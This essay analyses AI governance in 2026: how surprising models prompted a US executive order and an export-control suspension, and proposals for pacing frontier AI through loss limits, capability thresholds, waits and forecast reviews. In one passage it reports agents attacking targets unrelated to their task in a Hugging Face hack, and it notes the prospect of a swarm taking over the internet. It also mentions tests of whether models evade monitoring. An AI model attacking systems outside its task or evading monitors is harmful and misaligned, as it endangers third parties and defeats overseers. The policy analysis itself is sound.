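Governments that already had suitable laws moved fastest. Italy's privacy regulator could use existing data-protection law, and China added to rules it had already made for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The EU took longer, but it could add the new rules to a draft law already under negotiation. Biden relied on an executive order, which the next president could cancel without Congress.

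American legislators introduced many AI bills but passed few. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but Congress passed no comprehensive law. State legislators introduced 191 bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14 of them. This record fits Downs's cycle fairly well. By the time some officials cited GPT-5 as a reason to worry less, the federal government had already turned from regulating AI to promoting it.

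Downs also expected that bodies created during a period of alarm would outlast it. Britain's institute is the clearest example, as it was testing Mythos Preview more than two years after its founding.

### Eight weeks from Mythos Preview to an executive order

In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) recalls telling someone from the national security world that he had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade. The person laughed and said, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." That is an exaggeration, given what happened after ChatGPT, but Rinehart agrees that Mythos Preview changed the terms of the debate in an administration that had strongly favored innovation over regulation.

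The first official response was Bessent and Powell's meeting with bank executives on the day of Anthropic's announcement. Officials had known about the model beforehand, and Bloomberg reported that many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, so the timing need not indicate panic. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, gave the same explanation for the timing on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He said the purpose was to make sure the banks knew about the risks. The meeting was a modest response to an uncertain warning and took little effort.

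A broader response, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, almost failed. On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of five technology companies to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how a few last-minute calls stopped the signing, even though the order disclaimed any power to compel companies. On June 2 Trump signed a version nearly identical to a leaked May draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026).

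One important change, among the few made, shortened the period in which the government could have access to a powerful new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The new limit is 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The access is voluntary, and the full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using the section on new models to create a mandatory licensing system.

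The order's other, more practical measures required federal agencies to strengthen their own defenses within 30 days and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and help get them fixed. The clearinghouse was a sensible priority because, by late May, developers had patched only a small fraction of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

The order's timing was a response to surprise, but its contents respond mainly to how capable models are. Anthropic says it worked with the government for the ten weeks before June 30 as officials developed the order's approach, so this work began about two weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) likewise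 justified the order by citing what models can do, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits with little human help.

Other officials also saw the danger changing. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a June conference where Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute said cyber defense had long relied on attacks being slow, expensive and dependent on experts. The institute's tests suggested this was changing. Another speaker, Simon MacDougall, said the biggest events don't always lead to new regulation, because timing, public pressure and media coverage also matter.

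### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers.

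The government said it issued the order because of a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. It lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known time the United States has used export controls against a particular frontier model.

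A surprising jump in ability doesn't explain the order well. Fable 5 was barely ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index, if at all, and Mythos Preview had already shown what Anthropic's models could do in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If officials were surprised, it may have been by hearing of a weakness so soon rather than by the model's abilities.

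The model's level of capability alone doesn't explain the order either, since the underlying model was just as capable when the government lifted the order as when it issued it. Only the safeguards and Anthropic's commitments to the government had changed, so the specific fault most likely triggered the order.

Still, officials would hardly have reacted this way to a fault in a weak model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could do everything described in the report that worried the government. If so, the fault itself added very little danger. The officials' worry makes sense only if they thought a similar fault might expose the model's stronger abilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and on June 12 the government couldn't be sure how far the problem extended.

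Politics may also have played a part. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration had been fighting with Anthropic since February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others blamed Anthropic's own warnings. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

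Soon after it acted against Anthropic, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a government-mandated preview of GPT-5.6 before its wider release in July. This suggests that officials had started to act on a model's capabilities before anyone reported a problem with it.

Export controls were an odd choice, because American and foreign criminals alike can exploit a weakness in a model's safeguards, but the order applied only to foreigners. It affected everyone else only because Anthropic could not tell users apart. Ten days earlier, Trump had given agencies 60 days to design a test, a threshold and a voluntary process for powerful models. None of these was due yet, so officials used a power they already had, as Italy's regulator had done with ChatGPT. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider,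 2026), the order was a private letter, and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive seems to have helped prompt it.

The order also surprised other governments. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that leaders at the G7 summit that month discussed the need for "tech sovereignty" so that their countries would not have to rely on American companies. They had learned that Washington could cut off their access to a model within hours. This surprise was about American policy and had little to do with Fable 5's capabilities.

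### The autumn warnings about faster AI research

Politicians can also become alarmed without a new model. In September, Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. One House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Within days, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Gold and Wu found that the alarm had not produced agreement on what to do (2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).

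The evidence published on November 5 was more systematic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing power and staff. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

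The size of the speedup is much less certain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio's suspicion is reasonable, because a company that seems to be accelerating attracts investors. However, METR disclosed the redactions, and the low end of its range is a barely noticeable speedup.

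METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

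The policy response so far consists mostly of proposals. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, urges heads of government to prepare for AI making years of progress within months. By early December, according to Transformer, members of Congress had proposed three major plans for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law. One of the plans would allow limits on how fast models improve. METR published its findings two days after midterm elections in which AI was an issue, so it is hard to know how much the findings contributed to these plans.

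One month is too short to say that governments ignored the evidence, since Trump took eight weeks to sign an order after Mythos Preview. But the November findings were also harder to act on. Mythos Preview threatened identifiable victims, such as banks, and officials could warn them so that they could repair their software. METR's main finding was a ratio with a wide range, based largely on evidence that Anthropic had kept out of the published report, and it suggested no similarly simple remedy.

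### Overreaction, neglect and the wrong risk

If surprise distorts policy, we should expect governments to sometimes overreact to a surprising model, underreact to a danger that everyone expects, or focus on a danger that isn't the most important one.

The Fable 5 order looks most like an overreaction. Anthropic says it cut off hundreds of millions of people from the product, and it lasted almost three weeks. The fault that prompted it seems to have revealed only capabilities that other models also had. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. But officials reversed the order quickly, and a short pause can be reasonable while people find out how serious a problem is. Italy's block on ChatGPT was similarly brief. The executive order that followed Mythos Preview doesn't look like an overreaction, since it relied on voluntary cooperation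 and improved defenses that needed work anyway.

Some of the clearest signs of neglect are in biology. A tally of official responses to major AI advances found that, by the end of 2025, none of the United States, Britain, China and the EU had binding rules aimed at AI tools that predict protein structures, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 from 2020. Researchers have shown that related tools can redesign known toxins so that the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order often misses them, although a software update fixed most of the problem. But something other than surprise may explain the lack of rules. Protein tools are very useful to medicine, and nobody is known to have caused a disaster with one.

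METR's review also suggests neglect. If Anthropic's models did cross the early-warning threshold by mid-July, outsiders took almost four months to publish a finding that this was plausible. No release or accident marked the moment, and even people inside the company were unsure. But governments don't always need a surprise to act. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released.

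Moderate evidence suggests that attention goes to the wrong risk. The June executive order defines a covered model by its hacking abilities. A model that could greatly speed up AI research would come under the order only if it was also good at hacking. The two skills probably go together, since both depend on programming, but the government would be relying on a measure of hacking to detect a different danger.

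Public sympathy can also shape which risks get attention. At the conference Bracy reported on, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said that society has a very low tolerance for harm to children and predicted that further incidents would lead to more regulation. These harms deserve a response, but a law written after a chatbot injures a child might do little about cyberattacks or automated research, and legislators might then feel that they had dealt with AI.

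### Should advocates wait for a warning shot?

Some people who want stronger AI policy expect a *warning shot*, an alarming event that falls short of catastrophe, to make their proposals politically possible. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht argues that they shouldn't count on it. He compares them to French defense planners in the 1930s, who responded to German rearmament by finishing the Maginot Line. Its fortifications were suited to the previous war, and the German army went around them in 1940.

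His first objection is that dangerous progress may not produce a shock. Good safeguards could stop amateurs from doing harm with AI, leaving only skilled and well-funded attackers, so the first visible attack might be a terrible one. Near misses rarely make national headlines. Job losses could build up slowly, with companies hiring slightly fewer people each year, until it was too late to prevent them.

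People could also fail to recognize a shock. An AI-assisted cyberattack may look like the work of a talented criminal group, and investigators might need months to discover AI's role, by which time the government would have turned to other issues. Leicht points to Covid-19, where serious public discussion of a possible laboratory leak began only years after the pandemic started and led to little change in laboratory safety. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that if a pandemic that killed millions couldn't persuade governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, a smaller AI disaster probably wouldn't persuade them to coordinate on AI.

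Finally, a shock could bring the wrong people and problems to the center of the debate. Leicht suggests that the first big scandal might involve a deepfake that causes a stock market panic rather than one of the most catastrophic harms, which AI companies have stronger reasons to prevent. He cites the public reaction to DeepSeek R1 as a case where a fairly marginal technical event drew media attention, which then attracted more attention. He also thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians take positions then and find them hard to abandon later.

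The events of 2026 support only part of this case. Mythos Preview led to an executive order as a warning, without a disaster, so governments sometimes respond before anyone gets hurt. It also came more than three years after ChatGPT first gave politicians a reason to form opinions about AI, which counts against the idea that only the first shock matters. But the June order fits well with Leicht's prediction that a shock in one area would bring improvements only in that area.

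His argument is stronger when its parts are combined. For a warning shot to fix policy, it has to happen in time, people have to recognize that AI was involved, they have to focus on the right risk, and somebody has to have a workable plan. Suppose each condition has a 70% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been. The chance of meeting all four is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The 70% figure is invented, but it illustrates why depending on a warning shot could be a mistake even if one is fairly likely.

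The usual reply is that shocks still offer some of the few chances to change policy. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, years of careful advocacy may achieve almost nothing until outside attention weakens the control of the people who normally manage an issue. Advocates who ignore shocks would then miss most opportunities for large changes. They can prepare for the next shock by drafting laws, training officials and building alliances.

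The aftermath of ChatGPT gives this reply some support. The EU already had a draft law and used the attention to strengthen it, while Biden had to rely on an executive order that his successor revoked. Britain complicates the comparison because it had no draft law but still created a lasting institute within months. A handful of cases can't settle the question, especially when the countries differ in many other ways.

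Leicht accepts that shocks can help and wants people to prepare for them better. He recommends investing in ways to identify AI's role in an attack while the public is still paying attention. He also advises people who work on advanced AI to ally with unions and other groups that might suddenly become influential. Preparation matters partly because an opportunity can disappear quickly. In May, the White House invited executives to a signing ceremony and called it off about a day later.

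## When is surprise a good guide to risk, and what rules would not depend on it?

Governments and companies that prepare for dangerous AI often act when a model surprises them. They have good reasons to take surprises seriously, but surprise is a reliable guide to risk only when defenses have kept up with what people already expect. Some rules for when to act don't depend on surprise at all.

### What a missed forecast reveals

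Plans for dealing with AI assume a certain rate of progress. If a model does much better than expected, some of those assumptions are probably wrong. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared about seven months ahead of trend, a bank that had planned to fix its software over the summer needed a new schedule, even if nobody had attacked it yet.

Surprises should also make people less sure of their next forecast. In mid-November, Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record on its index was 164 to 174, or five points either side of 169. Suppose three out of ten such ranges missed the actual result. If they were true 90% ranges, three or more misses would happen only about 7% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, a forecaster who misses three times in ten needs ranges about 1.6 times as wide, so five points either side would become eight. With progress of 14 points a year, the extra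 three points mean a model could plausibly reach a given level about two and a half months earlier than the old range allowed. Safeguards would have to be ready that much sooner, even if the central forecast stayed the same.

A surprise on one test is also evidence about untested abilities. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a model that beats expectations in mathematics will probably beat them in other subjects too.

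Focusing on surprises also saves effort. Operators in a power plant's control room don't constantly watch every dial, because alarms alert them to readings outside the normal range. Officials could likewise focus on surprising AI releases, but only if the expected ones are safe.

### Accidents as signals

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described research in which people rated the risk of dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Their ratings depended heavily on how much they dreaded a hazard and how unfamiliar it seemed, while experts' ratings followed the number of deaths more closely.

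Slovic argues that an accident can matter more as a signal of future risk than for its direct harm. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains and don't think the crash makes another more likely. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause an uproar if people take it as a sign that worse accidents are coming. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter rules and enormous costs for the industry.

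Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats the hack of Hugging Face as this kind of signal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. Although that timing is speculative, he is right that the damage is a poor measure of what the incident revealed about how agents behave.

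People can also read too much into a signal. Slovic explained why people react strongly to some accidents, but his explanation doesn't show that those reactions are proportionate. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because more nuclear power would have meant less air pollution. If they are right, fear of an unfamiliar danger increased the harm from air pollution, a familiar one.

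### When preparedness falls behind expectations

The harm a model can do depends on what people have prepared for, which may be very different from what they expected. *Preparedness* is the level of AI ability that existing defenses, laws and institutions can handle. A simple way to think about the danger is:

unprotected risk = level − preparedness

This formula and the three cases below are invented for illustration and don't come from any published source. Preparedness is 100 in every case.

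| Model | Expected level | Actual level | Surprise | Unprotected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | +10 | 10 |
| B | 130 | 130 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 130 | 120 | −10 | 20 |

The models rank A, B, C by surprise but B, C, A by unprotected risk. Model A would probably cause the most alarm, although it is the least dangerous. Model C would be a disappointment despite having twice the unprotected risk of A.

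Since a model's level equals its expected level plus the surprise, we can rewrite the formula:

unprotected risk = surprise + (expected level − preparedness)

The term in brackets is the danger that people expected but hadn't prepared for. If they prepare for exactly what they expect, this term is zero, and surprise equals unprotected risk. For models B and C it is 30, which matters far more than the surprise.

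In 2026, cybersecurity looked more like case B than case A. Mythos Preview's early arrival deserved attention, but software developers were already struggling to handle the flaws that people found using older models. A model that arrived on schedule could also have done a lot of damage.

The formula leaves out who can use a model. It also treats preparedness as one number, even though a country could be well prepared for online fraud and badly prepared for a new virus. Nobody has a good way to measure preparedness on the same scale as a model's abilities.

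### Three kinds of rule

Rules can make the response to a model depend less on whether it surprises people. Most proposals set a fixed level, limit the pace of progress, or require forecasts and a review when those forecasts are wrong.

| Kind of rule | Example | How it depends on expectations | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | The EU AI Act's computing threshold | Lawmakers choose the level based on what they expect to be dangerous | The level becomes outdated, or nobody can measure it well |
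| Pace limit | A shared limit on how well models predict text | Companies or officials have to guess where progress becomes dangerous | Companies make progress that the measure misses |
| Forecast with review | A required estimate of when a company will reach the next risk level | The forecast is part of the rule | Companies make vague or self-serving forecasts |

### Why fixed levels become outdated

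Lawmakers chose the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations based on the models and training methods they knew. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a company could match a model that once needed 10²⁵ calculations with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, as computing became cheaper, many ordinary models would exceed the threshold.

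Efficient training may already be a problem for other laws. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, including some of the world's most advanced models. These could still be above the EU's threshold. But California's AI transparency law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so they may not count, depending on how Anthropic measured their training.

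Thresholds based on cost have the same weakness. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released R1, which was widely reported to have cost less than $6 million to train. That figure was incomplete, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. But if SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed a new law to lower the threshold.

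Winter and Bullock recommend letting a government agency set such definitions, because it can update them faster than a legislature. They acknowledge that agencies are less accountable to voters. The EU's law allows some updating, but other parts are fixed, such as its focus on individual models instead of the companies that make them. This has caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one.

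Capability thresholds are less likely to become outdated because they describe the danger directly. A model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon is dangerous however little computing power it needed. But someone has to test for each ability, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. A capability threshold also covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

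### A limit on how well models predict text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI companies should compare their models by how well they predict text. This measure could give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can then give it new text and check the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average result is the model's *pretraining loss*, or *log-perplexity*:

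log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Better predictions give a lower log-perplexity. A value of 0.69 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

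On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

Both proposals would hold back AI capabilities until preparedness improved. They would apply whether or not a model was expected, so they address the main weakness of relying on surprise.

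OpenAI's figures suggest there may be little time to agree on the first limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the old pace and about 15 months at the new one.

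That acceleration might be partly an illusion. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of the company's measurement method. OpenAI also acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text.

### Kaplan's objections to a loss limit

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 by publishing the company's loss figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

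Faisal reports the figures behind this objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The first three models had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a lower bound on its capabilities but not an upper one.

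Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could spend the time looking for better training methods as well. These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed using other measurements too.

Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If the first divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the second into 1,600, their average losses are 0.80 and 0.625, and only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70.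 Researchers could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, and several people at OpenAI replied that an adjustment would be easy.

In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that companies could cheat by making a model's measured loss worse without much harm to the skills they care about. Davidmanheim agrees this is possible but thinks most other measures would be easier to game.

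Stein-Perlman's other objection, which applies to any limit on finished models, is that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force. If a limit held the best models at 174 points for a year while research continued at its usual pace, companies might gain 14 points almost at once when the limit ended. It would then have delayed a surprise and made it larger. He would rather limit the computing power companies can use.

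Nobody knows exactly where a loss limit should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an informed guess, and a limit based on it could take effect too late.

Kaplan would instead combine three kinds of evidence. Companies would measure the capabilities of finished models, test whether the models can evade monitoring, and estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would catch a model like o3, but the estimate of research speedup is very uncertain. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from a 30% speedup to a tripling of the pace.

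### Slowing down to catch up

A slowdown reduces risk only if people use the extra time well. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI. He thinks today's models are capable enough to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Suppose the level of AI rises 14 points a year and preparedness rises 8, so unprotected risk grows by 6. If a slowdown halves the rise in AI to 7 points, the risk shrinks by a point a year. But if work on defenses also slows by half, the risk keeps growing by 3 points a year. These figures are invented, but they show why the use of the extra time matters as much as the slowdown.

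In November, Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a complete halt but called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. He also proposed speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models in general.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei considered two ways to slow development. Governments could limit the computing power available for AI research or block new models until companies had better safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

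Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the pretraining of its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no specific incident had prompted it, but his September essay had cited both the Hugging Face hack and unexpectedly fast progress, so surprise probably influenced the decision.

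Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, which should help preparedness catch up. However, Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to do research on making AI more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60 days. A fixed wait doesn't depend on a forecast or a measurement of progress, and it would matter most if AI started building its successors very quickly.

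In the earlier example of a feedback loop, the first generation of models takes six months to build and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Eleven generations would take about 27 months without waits between them, 32 months with 14-day waits, and 47 months with 60-day waits. However fast the models became, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year. But these figures assume that all progress stops during each wait. People and older models would continue working, so the real delay would be shorter.

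### Who would set the pace

AI companies have a stake in the rules they propose. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An earlier call for a pause drew similar suspicions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public.

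The six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity, since Anthropic's rivals could use the time to catch up. But the company had little to lose from a rule that slowed everyone else too. Amodei also says that Anthropic leads by example, which persuades other companies to adopt safer practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence also encourages its rivals to race, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

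Outsiders would also need to check whether companies were obeying a limit. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports that Anthropic didn't let METR assess how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted information that it said could help other developers move faster. Publishing the best evidence about the pace of AI progress could therefore speed up that progress.

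Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed a partial solution, which is to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies use their computing power. Independent evaluators inside Anthropic would monitor these figures.

Companies may also need the government's help to agree on limits, since Amodei says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a specified level, and suggests it may be good to start with national rules before seeking an international agreement.

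The draft SAFE AI Act would be one way to do this. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. Developers could still be liable if a limit was badly chosen and failed to stop a harmful model, but only after someone had been harmed. The bill was still a discussion draft in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

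### Forecasts with a review

Another approach is to require companies to write down what they expect and reconsider their plans when those expectations prove wrong. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, already contains parts of this approach.

Companies that sign the safety chapter define levels of risk for their models. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

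The code also requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for models becoming more capable after testing, for tests that fail to reveal a model's full abilities, and for safeguards that work less well than expected. Companies should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which matters because forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress.

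The code requires companies to review their safety plans at least once a year, or sooner if there is good reason to think the plans are no longer adequate. But it doesn't specify the size of the safety margin or how wrong a forecast has to be to require a review.

A stricter version could require a company to finish its safeguards by the early end of its forecast range. Suppose a company expects its models to reach a dangerous level of capability in 18 months, with a 90% range of 10 to 26 months. It would have to finish its safeguards by month 10. If a model reached that level in month 8, the company would stop to review both its forecast and its safeguards.

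But this would still miss a model that arrived on schedule before the safeguards were ready, as in case B. The rule would therefore also need to require the company to stop if the safeguards were not finished by month 10, even if its forecast was perfect.

Requiring companies to prepare for the early end of their forecast range would also discourage vague forecasts. A company could avoid being wrong by predicting anything from 4 to 40 months, but then its safeguards would have to be ready by month 4. It could still gain time by making its whole range too late. Independent forecasts could expose this, but companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't.

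### Preparing to regulate without regulating early

Winter and Bullock propose *radical optionality*, a way to prepare that depends less on any one forecast. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend enormous sums on building the ability to regulate well later.

Their argument rests on four assumptions. AI as important as the Industrial Revolution might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight. And institutions that can provide this oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the danger is obvious.

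A rule that fits the models available when it passes might fit newer models poorly by the time it takes effect. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, most measures would begin after 18 months. At the recent pace, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise about 21 points in that time. The time horizon, which has recently doubled every 3.6 months, would double five times and become 32 times as long.

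Winter and Bullock are skeptical of laws that regulate a technology before anyone understands it. In 1992, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Official forecasts can be just as unreliable. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

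They therefore want governments to start by gathering information. Companies would report on their models, auditors would check the reports, and employees could warn officials about dangers without losing their jobs. Governments would test models themselves and share the results with allies. They could also pass *if-then* rules, which take effect only when a specified condition is met, so that lawmakers can agree on a response before they know when they will need it.

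Winter and Bullock think governments should pay for almost any realistic measure of this kind, even one with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. A measure with a 5% chance of success is worthwhile if success would bring benefits worth more than 20 times its cost. That is plausible when the stakes are this high, but the same reasoning could justify almost any project whose supporters promised large enough benefits. Governments also can't immediately get the experts needed to test advanced models just by spending money.

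People who oppose most regulation might reply that governments with new powers will be tempted to use them. The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline shows how much disruption a hasty decision can cause. Winter and Bullock think better-informed governments would be less heavy-handed in an emergency. The order partly supports their view, because officials acted before a better process was ready.

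People who want stricter rules have the opposite concern, that new powers are useless if officials don't use them. Officials who wait for a shock before acting would still miss a danger that arrived as predicted. If-then rules help only if lawmakers choose the right conditions and don't later weaken them.

There may also be too little time left. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures to preserve options and provide better information were "not enough", though they had seemed like all that was possible. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation could stop being sufficient if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. They published their essay in April, seven months before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled.
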